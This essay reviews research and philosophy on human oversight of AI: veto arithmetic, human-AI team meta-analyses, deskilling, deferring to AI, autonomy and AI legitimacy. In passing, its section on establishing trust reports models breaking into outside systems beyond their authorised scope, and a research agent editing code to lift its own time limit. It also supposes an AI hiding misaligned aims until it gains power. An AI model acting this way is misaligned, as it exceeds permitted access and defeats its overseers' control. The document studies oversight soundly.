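In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how well doctors who are right 80% of the time could check an AI that is right 90% of the time. The answer depends on how often the doctors and the AI are wrong about the same patients. Suppose the task is to decide whether each of 100 patients has a disease. The AI is wrong about 10 patients, and the doctor, judging alone, would be wrong about 20.

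Suppose an AI gives the correct yes-or-no diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor does so for 80. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about two patients. They disagree about 26, and the doctor is right about eight of these. If she always overrides the AI when they disagree, accuracy falls to her own 80%. If she overrides it only in the eight cases where she is right, accuracy rises to 98%. To improve on the AI, she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override it when she is right as when she is wrong.

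If she instead misjudges all 10 of the patients the AI misjudges, they disagree about only 10 others, and the AI is right about all of those, so vetoing the AI can't help even though she is as accurate as before. If their errors never coincide, they disagree about 30 patients. She is right about 10 of them and the AI about the other 20, so choosing the right answer each time would leave no errors. But if she knows only that they disagree, she should still side with the AI.

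An AI can make a human check easier by showing when it is unsure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that an AI can be more useful to a human decision-maker than a more accurate one if its confidence better indicates when it is wrong. But a person whose own accuracy is very low should follow the AI regardless of its confidence.

Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs four things: access to the relevant facts, enough power over the system, control over her own actions and suitable intentions. A hospital can hire someone well motivated and give her power, but it may not be able to let her see the AI's mistakes. Mistakes are even harder to see in the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the records of their work as dense, long, quickly generated and scattered across components that can change or disappear.

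### What studies of human checks have found

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed the 41 policy documents that Sterz and colleagues cite him on. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect.

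People make both kinds of error that the reviewer formula includes. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, so they would have let many errors through. US judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and Green considers these overrides mostly harmful. Explanations of an algorithm's output often didn't help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

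Green explains the failures with an idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that overseeing automation can be "an impossible task". Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. The task isn't always impossible, since the doctor who is right 80% of the time could in principle raise the AI's accuracy to 98%. But she would have to know which of her disagreements to trust, and Green's evidence suggests that people usually don't know this.

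A check that doesn't work can also make people less careful about the system. Green argues that such a check lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then blame frontline staff when something goes wrong. In-Mind adds that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if her approval didn't make it more accurate.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm decides a case. He wants people to have more control earlier. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human check works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. His evidence therefore counts against relying on case-by-case vetoes, but not against having people decide whether to use a system at all.

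Experiments that also test the AI alone give a more direct measure. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

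The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

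These experiments mostly used older and simpler AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, on their own, showed no overall effect, so the loss might have been disappearing. A later analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 worse with outliers excluded.

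This estimate is less secure than you might expect from the number of papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems studied are probably older than those in use now. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

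Both meta-analyses measure average performance, so they are more informative about the overseer with a correction value of −0.59 than about the one guarding against a loss of 5,000. The second overseer's value depends on whether people notice big mistakes. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to adjust those with larger errors and, when they did adjust them, tended to make smaller changes. An overseer who behaved this way might stop far fewer than 80% of the disasters she was employed to prevent.

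### Committing in advance to defer

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that in some situations people should give up their veto in advance. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. Telling an overseer to use her veto only when she feels sure won't solve this, because she feels sure in the difficult cases she mistakes for easy ones.

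Himmelreich compares a decision-maker who knows this about herself to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song without following it. She should commit to deferring to the AI before she sees the case. If she doesn't, he thinks third parties are permitted to make that commitment for her. For example, an employer or regulator might remove the override button.

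A commitment to defer gains 0.59 per action in the low-stakes example but loses 3 in the high-stakes one, so people need to know the stakes and the error rates before they make that commitment. They also need evidence of how the AI performs on the cases that people find hard, because an AI that is better on average could still be worse on those. If it is, the overseer's misplaced confidence may do less damage than the commitment would.

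A commitment to follow an AI's judgment can include conditions. Odysseus told his crew when to untie him. A hospital could promise to follow the AI on routine scans and keep a veto over operations that might kill a patient, or it could let the promise lapse whenever it installs a new version of the AI. The people who write such conditions are still overseeing the AI, but they judge a whole class of cases, with time to look at the evidence, instead of one case at a time.

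The claim about third parties needs more support. A doctor who binds herself has accepted the evidence and can be said to choose the result. If a regulator binds her instead, somebody else has made the choice, even though the accuracy figures may be the same. Better accuracy may give the regulator a reason to bind her, but it doesn't explain why the regulator is entitled to do so.

### What happens to overseers' skills

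A doctor who always defers to AI may eventually lose the ability to judge without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the general point that overseers stay competent through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. In the high-stakes example, an overseer whose chance of stopping a disaster fell from 80% to 40% would be worth about 1 per action instead of 3.

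There is little direct evidence of this decline, though the World Economic Forum treats it as already happening. Much of the discussion concerns a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after.

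*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the study compared 795 earlier procedures with 648 later ones without randomising, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. Margondai and colleagues report that critics found differences between the two groups of patients. The critics also pointed out that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, though it would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

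A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but the before and after results were almost the same once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each procedure.

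This is only partly reassuring, because the trial had too few doctors to rule out a modest loss of skill. The AI also didn't measurably help the experienced group, so they may never have come to depend on it. Neither study compared its doctors with similar ones who had never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines skill loss by that comparison and calls the evidence so far "nascent".

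Evidence from other fields suggests the effect depends on the skill and on how people use the system. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are the skills an overseer needs. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help showed weaker understanding and debugging, especially if they used it passively. Novices may be a bigger concern than experts, because someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skills to check the AI's work.

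Design can apparently reduce deskilling. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to help people decide what to hand over to an AI assistant. When they later worked without the AI, people who had received this feedback did about as well as people who had never had the AI. The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots already have to do. If people decide real cases for practice, some patients or claimants will get the worse decision-maker, but overseers could instead practise on cases that the AI decides separately.

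### How people would know that the AI is better

Himmelreich's argument, like every argument for deferring to a better AI, assumes somebody has established that the AI is better. To do that, people need evidence that doesn't come from the AI. They also need to know that it is still using its judgment for their purposes, which accuracy scores don't measure. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that highly capable models had gone beyond their authorised scope during cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of outside organisations.

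Passi and Singh describe a milder case from 2024 in *The Oversight Fallacy*. An AI system for automating research ran experiments under a time limit. When some took too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The system judged correctly that a longer limit would let the experiments finish, so an overseer who looked only for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

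The best reason to keep a human check on an AI with better judgment is probably that people need independent evidence about the system, but they can often get that evidence without vetoing its decisions. If an overseer reviews one action in 100 after it has happened, she can't stop a good action by mistake, so the review takes only her time. If she finds that the share of bad actions has risen from 1% back to 10%, people can restore her veto, which is then worth 3.1 per action. But the review comes too late to stop the actions it examines, so it can't be the only safeguard against an irreversible disaster.

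The evidence also has to be independent of the AI's answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Its studies all asked about small visual details in films, so the effect may be weaker among experts judging familiar material. Auditors can avoid the problem by judging each sampled case before they see the AI's decision. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms when they have to decide first, and deciding first would also give auditors the practice they need to stay competent.

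### Until trust is earned, or for good?

When verdicts are factual, people can estimate how long the checking has to last. If auditors examine about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 of all decisions is bad. If they examine about 3,000 and find none, they can be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is.

In the high-stakes example, the overseer's veto breaks even when one action in 4,000 is bad. People would therefore need to see about 12,000 decisions without a bad action before dropping her veto with the same confidence. If the true rate were still one in 1,000, they should expect about 12 bad actions over that many decisions, each causing a loss of 5,000 unless she stopped it, so it makes sense to keep her veto while they gather the evidence. Establishing trust takes fewer decisions where errors are frequent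 and small than where they are rare and disastrous, but in both cases this reason for a veto eventually stops applying.

Passi and Singh disagree, arguing that human oversight of AI agents will always be necessary because failure is a normal part of how agents work. Better agents, they say, will fail less often but will still fail. This premise is plausible, but it doesn't show that oversight will always be necessary. The AI that gets one action in 100 wrong still fails, and the overseer with a veto makes its results worse. Passi and Singh also observe that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. If so, the overseer's chance of catching an error falls as errors become rarer, which weakens the case for a permanent veto.

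A better argument for checking indefinitely is that the evidence goes out of date. A clean record covers only one system doing one kind of work. When a developer replaces the model or a hospital gives it a new task, people have to gather much of the evidence again. If developers keep releasing new models faster than people can test them, the checking never finishes. People would still be checking each system only until they had reason to trust it, but they would have to start again with each new one.

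Doubts about an AI's aims are harder to remove by counting its good decisions. An AI whose aims differed from the intended ones could make excellent decisions for as long as that served its purposes, so another thousand might be little evidence of what it would do with more power. An overseer who approves those decisions one by one learns no more about its aims than someone who reads the totals. Such doubts are a reason to test the AI in unusual situations and keep the power to withdraw it, for as long as the possible harm is large enough to justify the expense. They are a much weaker reason to have somebody approve every scan.

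A second AI could also provide the independent check instead of a human, provided that the two AIs don't make the same mistakes or share the same unwanted aims. But people would need a reason to trust the second AI, and if a third AI checked the second, they would need a reason to trust that one too. Eventually they have to rely on something they can judge for themselves, such as whether patients recover or whether the money arrives.

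How far people can rely on such evidence depends on what the AI is supposed to be better at. People can often check factual judgments against outcomes that anyone can observe. An AI that serves people's wants has to learn them from the people themselves, and because those wants change, it will probably have to keep asking. This gives people a permanent role, but one closer to answering a question than to holding a veto. Moral judgments can't be tested in either way. If an AI disagrees with nearly everyone about a moral question, it may have seen something that people have missed or it may be badly wrong, and no later result will show which. People can examine its arguments, but an AI with much better judgment than theirs could probably make a bad argument look good.

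## Autonomy as a reason to keep deciding for ourselves

Once an AI system makes better decisions than people do, anyone who still wants people to decide needs a reason other than accuracy. The usual reason is autonomy. How much human decision-making this justifies depends on what people gain from making a choice themselves, apart from a good result, and on whether they still gain it when a human official chooses for them.

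### What people gain from choosing

In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) starts from the idea that it is often good for people when what happens to them depends on how they respond to a set of alternatives. He describes three kinds of value a choice can have, which he calls predictive, demonstrative and symbolic.

A choice has predictive value when it is a good guide to what will satisfy the chooser. People order for themselves in restaurants mainly because that makes them likely to get what they want. This value depends on the conditions, since someone who is drunk or trying to impress companions may order badly. It also depends on who else could choose. In an exotic restaurant, Scanlon might get a better meal if his more sophisticated friends ordered for him.

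Demonstrative value comes from the way a choice reflects the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose something she liked better, because the present means more if it shows his feelings and his thoughts about the occasion. He also wants to pick the pictures for his own walls and, even more strongly, to choose his career and how he lives. Sometimes this value is negative. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, he might prefer that somebody else decide, so that nobody reads the result as his judgment about merit and loyalty.

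Symbolic value concerns a person's standing. When people normally make a choice for themselves, taking it away from someone implies that she is less competent than others. Scanlon might order his own dinner for this reason, even when he knows his friends would choose better.

A better-informed AI could completely replace the predictive value of choosing for ourselves, because that value depends on how well the alternatives would do. It could replace much less of the demonstrative value. An AI that knew Scanlon well enough might pick the same present for his wife that he would have picked, but the present would no longer show that he had remembered what she likes or taken the trouble to look. He could still use the AI to rule out things she already owns.

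The symbolic value of making a choice oneself depends on who else gives it up. If an AI planned the budgets of welfare claimants while everyone else managed their own money, this would mark claimants out as incompetent, however good the budgets were. Handing over a budget would not mark anyone out if nearly everyone used the same AI, just as people don't think less of a driver for using satellite navigation.

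Scanlon uses these values to explain when paternalism, restricting people's freedom for their own good, is likely to seem justified. The choice must risk a very serious loss, and people's own judgment must protect them poorly against it. The choice must also have little demonstrative value, meaning that it expresses little about the person making it. Finally, the mistake must be common, so that the law doesn't treat any group as inferior. If an AI had better judgment than everyone, human judgment would look like poor protection, and human mistakes would look common, across a great many choices. The case for restricting a choice would then depend mostly on how bad the loss is and how much the choice expresses about the person. People already disagree about both. Scanlon considers the freedom lost to seat-belt rules trivial but acknowledges that others don't.

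### When to let someone else decide

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz comes at the problem from the other side. As Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Raz asks why you should let someone else decide what you are to do, and answers that you may then be more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Raz calls this the service conception of authority, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

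- **The normal justification thesis:** the person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she tried to follow the authority's directives than if she didn't.
- **The independence condition:** on the matter in question, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- **The dependence thesis:** the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.

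Raz treats reasons as facts about what is worth doing. A patient has a reason to avoid a drug she is allergic to, even if she doesn't know about the allergy. An AI adviser with complete information about her reasons would still fail the dependence thesis if it steered her towards whatever earned its developer the most money.

If an authority meets the conditions, its directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons against it, rather than becoming one more reason for her to weigh. This follows from the purpose of having an authority. If she went back to her own judgment whenever she disagreed, she would lose the benefit of the authority's better judgment in exactly the cases where it made a difference.

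Raz doesn't think that a person who defers in this way gives up her self-reliance, because she uses her own judgment to recognise that someone else is better placed to decide. This seems to require that she can tell when someone is better placed. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz holds that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it, since otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". Kirby finds other parts of Raz's work that point the opposite way and argues that Raz has to choose between the two positions. Raz can say that authority leaves its subjects' self-reliance intact only if they must reliably believe in its legitimacy.

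People can easily come to believe for bad reasons that an AI is superior. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people are more inclined to see an AI as superior and defer to it when it displays its reasoning step by step. A person impressed by this may be right about the AI, but she can't know that without independent evidence, such as auditors gather from its past decisions.

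A person who ought to follow an AI's advice may not owe it obedience. Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that helping someone act better on her own reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over her. Someone who ignores excellent advice is foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser. This objection matters most when an AI would govern a whole community. Raz's conditions are still useful to a person deciding whether to take advice about her own life.

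### A drug dose and a career

Suppose a woman takes a blood-thinning drug. Too little could lead to a stroke and too much to serious bleeding. An AI adviser picks the right dose 95% of the time, she and her doctor do so 80% of the time, and she has good evidence for both figures. Following the AI makes her more likely to get the dose she has reason to take, so it meets the normal justification thesis. It also meets the independence condition, because few people express who they are through their dose of a drug, and so nearly all the value of choosing it is predictive.

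*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) implies that she should still consider her own evidence. Lange rejects the view that the output of a highly reliable AI should replace its user's reasons, partly because such systems are opaque and don't show when they are failing. He would instead treat the output as one part of the total evidence. If the woman notices unusual bruising, for example, she should take it into account before the next dose. This is a good reason to stay alert, and Lange presents it as a case for meaningful human oversight. But the argument concerns accuracy, so it weakens if the AI already has information about the bruising and a good record with patients like her.

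Whether she should take the drug at all depends partly on how she wants to live. If she is a keen climber, she has to weigh its benefits against the greater danger from a fall. The AI may know the probabilities far better than she does, but they don't determine how much risk she should accept for the sake of climbing. So she could sensibly defer to the AI on one part of her treatment and insist on deciding another.

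Now suppose she is thinking of leaving her job as an accountant to become a furniture maker, and the AI predicts that she would be slightly more satisfied if she stayed. The prediction may well be right, but the AI probably fails the independence condition, because choosing a career is one of the clearest cases in which people have reason to decide for themselves, even if they decide a little worse.

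The AI may not meet the normal justification thesis either. On Kirby's reading of Raz, autonomous people partly create what is valuable for them through their projects and commitments. Making good furniture will become one of her main reasons for doing things if she retrains, but other reasons will take its place if she stays. The AI might correctly predict that she would be glad of her choice either way. In that case, there may be no fact about which career is right for her until she chooses, and so nothing for the AI to judge more accurately than she can.

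The independence condition doesn't protect every personal choice, because other reasons can outweigh autonomy. If the AI knew that wood dust would trigger a fatal asthma attack, she would have an overwhelming reason to stay out of the workshop, but the AI could tell her that. An adviser can usually supply the facts and leave the decision to the person, which gives her most of the accuracy and preserves most of her autonomy. The conflict between accuracy and autonomy becomes serious when she can't understand the facts, or understands them and would still choose badly.

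### Valuing a menu

Economists have tried to formalise the value of choice by studying how people rank menus of options, which they call opportunity sets. In the model of Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, a person picks a menu now and one item from it later. She never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, and she may strictly prefer two menus combined to either on its own. If she knew what she would want, combining them could not help, because her favourite item would already be on one of them. Kreps shows that people who rank menus this way, given a further consistency condition, behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. A menu A is then worth the expected value of its best item:

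V(A) = E[max u(x)], taking the maximum over the items x in A

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use the example of someone who doesn't yet know whether she will want steak or salad. If each is equally likely, and the dish she turns out to want is worth 10 and the other 4, then a menu with only steak is worth 7 on average. A menu with both is worth 10, so having the choice adds 3. The same calculation gives the value of a perfect check on an AI, with the AI's proposed action in place of the dish.

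An AI that predicts her taste correctly 90% of the time could order one dish for her in advance, with an average value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Keeping the menu open would then add only 0.6, and this gain would shrink to zero as the AI's predictions became perfect. The gain is Scanlon's predictive value, which is purely instrumental.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, leave tastes out altogether and rank menus by how much freedom they offer. They assume that the ranking is consistent, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They then add three axioms:

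- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Each axiom looks harmless, but anyone who accepts them all must rank menus by the number of options. A steak-only menu ties with a soup-only menu, so after adding salad to both, steak and salad tie with soup and salad. A salad-only menu also ties with a pie-only menu, so after adding soup to both, soup and salad tie with soup and pie. Steak and salad therefore tie with soup and pie, and the same steps work for any two pairs. Three options always beat two, because steak and salad offer more freedom than salad alone, and adding soup to both keeps that order.

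Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, describes this as capturing an intrinsic aspect of freedom. Better predictions don't reduce it, as should be true of an intrinsic value. Two dishes still offer a diner more freedom than one, even if an AI knows for certain which one she will order.

Still, few people would accept counting options as a measure of freedom, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call it "naive". It makes a choice between surgery and medication only as free as a choice between two brands of the same pill, and adding a third brand would make the pills the freer choice. This happens because the third axiom treats adding a brand of pill to surgery the same as adding it to another brand, even though the first creates a real alternative and the second creates hardly any. The first axiom ignores quality, so a person whose only option is a job she loves is as free as one whose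 only option is a job she hates. That may be defensible as a claim about freedom, but it is much less plausible as a claim about what a set of options is worth to her.

Klemisch-Ahlert proposes comparing the range that the options cover as well as their number. Other economists count only the options whose removal would matter, or combine freedom with how well the person ends up. These are improvements, but they require someone to judge which differences are important. Raz's account of autonomy requires the same judgment, since he thinks autonomous people must be able to choose between diverse and valuable options.

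Intrinsic value is also hard to detect from behaviour, because Kreps's formula can produce a ranking by number of options. If a person thinks she is equally likely to want each of 10 dishes, and would get 1 from the dish she wants and 0 from any other, a menu of three dishes is worth 0.3 and a menu of four is worth 0.4. She ranks menus by length without valuing options for their own sake. Someone who sees only which menus people prefer therefore can't tell whether they value having options or are unsure what they will want. Ahn and Sarver also look at what people later choose from the menus, which shows whether they anticipated their tastes correctly. If someone keeps paying to have steak on the menu and never orders it, either she misjudges her tastes or she likes having the option. Experiments on what people will give up for control have to separate these explanations.

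### If autonomy matters only through welfare

Some people think autonomy matters only because it makes lives go better. On this welfarist view, the pleasure of deciding and anything people learn from it both count, but nobody has a reason to make a choice herself if letting someone else make it would make her life as a whole go better.

The best argument for this view starts from a familiar defence of freedom, that people should run their own lives because they know best what they want. If that is the reason, they should defer to anyone who knows better. In the menu example, suppose the woman misjudges her own appetite and orders the wrong dish 20% of the time. Her meals are then worth 8.8 on average when she orders and 9.4 when the AI does. She loses little at dinner, but people who misjudge careers or marriages that often could lose years of happiness. Anyone who wants them to keep deciding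 has to explain what justifies that risk.

One reply is that people want to decide some things themselves. An AI that really understood the woman would know that she wants to choose her own career, and so would leave the choice to her. A welfarist can accept this reply, but it protects only people who care about deciding. Scanlon's approach also protects people who don't, because he thinks moral arguments about institutions have to use "normalised" values. These are rough assumptions about how much various choices matter to people in general, even though some individuals disagree. On his view, an institution has a reason to offer everyone an important choice, including people who will happily let an AI make it for them.

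Deception is also a problem for the argument. Suppose the AI secretly steers the woman into the career it thinks best for her, while she believes she decided freely. She is as satisfied as she would have been after a real choice. If welfare is pleasant experience, she has lost nothing, which is hard to believe if she would be appalled to find out. If welfare is getting what one wants, she has lost something, because she wanted to make the decision and didn't. But a welfarist who says this is treating the decision as part of her welfare, not just a means to it. That is close to Raz's view that autonomy is an aspect of a good life. Unlike Raz, though, this welfarist can't say that something is missing from the life of a person who never cared whether she decided.

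Finally, the argument assumes that there is already a right answer for the AI to know. There usually is one about what to have for dinner, but with careers, what the woman wants may depend on which one she chooses. A welfarist could answer that the AI can still compare how well the two lives would go, and sometimes one would plainly be better. But when the lives are good in different ways, it is unclear what would make one comparison more accurate than another. The welfarist argument is therefore convincing about drug doses, where people want a result and don't mind who obtains it. It is less convincing about choices through which people work out what to care about, and better predictions do little to strengthen it in those cases.

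### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

All of this concerns people choosing for themselves. In much human oversight of AI, an official, such as the welfare caseworker, instead applies their own judgment to somebody else's case.

In Scanlon's normalised values, it is very important that people can choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important that they can choose what other people wear or how other people live. A housing office might have an AI assign tenants to flats and let a housing officer veto each assignment. If the officer notices that a flat is too far from a child's school, the tenant benefits, but that is error correction, which is already included in the reviewer formula. If the officer picks a different flat, the choice reflects the officer's priorities and not the tenant's, so it has no demonstrative value for her, and it doesn't treat her as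 competent to choose her own home. She may still prefer a person's attention to a machine's, but that is a preference about who decides for her.

The officer has some autonomy at stake too. Scanlon wants to write his own lectures even if a talented graduate student could write better ones, and officers may feel the same about their professional judgment. But the tenant lives with the officer's mistakes, and it would be hard to justify giving her a worse flat so that he could express himself in choosing it.

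Raz's conditions also imply that the tenant's autonomy is no reason for the officer to decide instead of the AI. If it is more important for her to choose her home than to get the best one, the independence condition rules out both the officer's authority and the AI's, and she should choose. If getting the best flat is more important, whoever serves her reasons better should decide, and that is the AI if its judgment is better. When two families want the same flat, neither can settle the matter by choosing for itself, so the office needs some authority to decide between them. That authority can't come from either family's right to run its own life.

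Autonomy is a much stronger reason for oversight when the person affected holds the power. The housing office could have the AI offer each tenant three flats, or let her ask for a human decision. The GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions is closer to this than the AI Act's duty to appoint overseers, because the right belongs to the person the decision is about. A professional can also act on someone else's autonomy by carrying out their choice, as when a doctor rejects an AI's treatment plan because the patient refuses it. A doctor who blocks a treatment the patient wants needs a different justification, such as safety.

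Giving someone a choice is not enough if the conditions are bad. In a later paper, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes a person rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a screen of software terms without reading them. A tenant with one minute to pick a flat would be in much the same position. The AI could also offer her three nearly identical flats in one building, which would count as three options on Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. Ryan (2012) points out in *Freedom* that such rankings take the set of possible options as given and ignore "negative freedoms", meaning freedom from interference by others. They therefore don't account for the power of whoever decides which options to offer.

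This suggests that the tenant's autonomy does support a job for human overseers. They could check that the AI offers her flats that differ in ways she cares about, and that she has the information and time she needs to choose. Scanlon thinks people can reasonably demand such conditions when an institution could easily provide them. An overseer could do this without being a better judge of flats than the AI, but would have to ask tenants what they want. If an AI also learned to do this job better than a human, the tenant's autonomy would give her no reason to insist on a human overseer, as long as she could still turn down whatever the AI offered.

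## Whether better judgment gives an AI a right to rule

Taxes, planning and policing need somebody with the right to decide for everyone. That right, called legitimacy, is different from governing well. A legitimate council can make foolish decisions, and a gang that seizes the town hall has no right to govern even if it decides wisely.

Suppose a city council is considering letting an AI system set the budget, taxes and planning rules. In trials, the AI has made better decisions than the council by every measure the residents care about. Philosophers disagree about whether that record would give the AI any right to make these decisions.

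### Rule by whoever rules best

The philosopher Richard Arneson's view of political authority implies that better judgment could give an AI a right to rule. He is an instrumentalist, which means he thinks the right form of government is whichever one produces the morally best results over time. On his view, nobody has a basic right to a share of power. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and like any such power, it is justified only if the people affected do better because of it. Parents hold power over their children on roughly these terms and can lose it if they use it badly. The view supports democracy for as long as democracy produces better results than the alternatives.

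If the city's AI really would govern better, an instrumentalist should want it to take over, provided the benefits outweigh the disruption of the change. "Better" has to cover fairness and people's rights as well as prosperity, so an AI that raised average incomes by evicting the poor would be governing worse.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this the strongest case for government by AI, but points out that the argument requires an independent standard for judging results and a way to notice when the AI falls short of it. If the AI is far more capable than the residents, it may understand better than they do whether the city's measures of success capture what they care about. The residents would then have to ask the AI whether it was governing well. An instrumentalist should worry about this too, since a ruler whose failures nobody can detect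 may not be the best one available. But this worry is about evidence, so someone who rejects instrumentalism altogether still has to say what would be wrong if the AI governed better and everybody knew it.

### Why an expert may not be the boss

David Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule, and calls the contrary inference the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dietician who knows exactly what you should eat has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund can therefore accept that political questions have correct answers, and that some people are better at finding them, without concluding that those people may rule. Darwall similarly objects to Raz that good advice doesn't create a duty to obey.

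Estlund also argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every qualified point of view, which means, roughly, every reasonable one. The view that one's neighbours exist to serve one doesn't qualify, but a view can qualify without being correct. Human experts tend to fail this requirement. If the city gave graduates extra votes, a reasonable resident could suspect that graduates share some unmeasured bias, perhaps related to class or race, that does more harm than their education does good.

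An AI might meet Estlund's requirement better than the graduates, because auditors could test it for bias on thousands of invented cases, which nobody can do to a social class. Reasonable residents might have no grounds left for rejecting its judgment on a question such as which streets will flood. They would still have plenty of grounds for rejecting its judgment on whether to spend more on nurseries or on care for the old, because they disagree about what governing well consists of. So the requirement doesn't rule out government by AI, but an AI is much more likely to meet it for narrow factual tasks than for setting the city's priorities.

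Courts have tried to separate expertise from authority. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations. The program could inform a sentence, as Rost puts it, but not determine it. This separation works while judges can still form their own view of a case. If a program became so much better than judges that they always followed it, it would in effect be deciding the sentences.

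### Control without commands

An AI can also control people without claiming any right to give orders. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish authority, the ability to give people real reasons to act by issuing a command, from coercive power, the ability to restrict what people are free to do. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed restricts its passengers without commanding them. Since AI systems restrict people far more often than they command them, Steingrüber and Baum think illegitimate coercion is a more promising complaint than illegitimate authority.

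Their subject is who should choose the norms that an AI follows, moral experts or everyone affected. They regard the AI as a means, and the people who choose its norms as the ones doing any coercing. Anyone who objects to leaving the choice to experts on grounds of coercion has to establish four things:

- An AI's norms can coerce the people who use it.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure could justify it.
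- Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, its user isn't coerced as long as she can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher. She would be coerced if everyone had to shop through that assistant. Experts could therefore avoid coercing people by always keeping several AIs with different norms available. The rules of democratic procedures rest on moral assumptions that some people reject, and whatever everyone could agree on may be too little to regulate an AI.

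The first claim is much easier to establish when the AI governs. A resident who dislikes her planning authority can't choose another one for her street, and moving house to get away from it is expensive.

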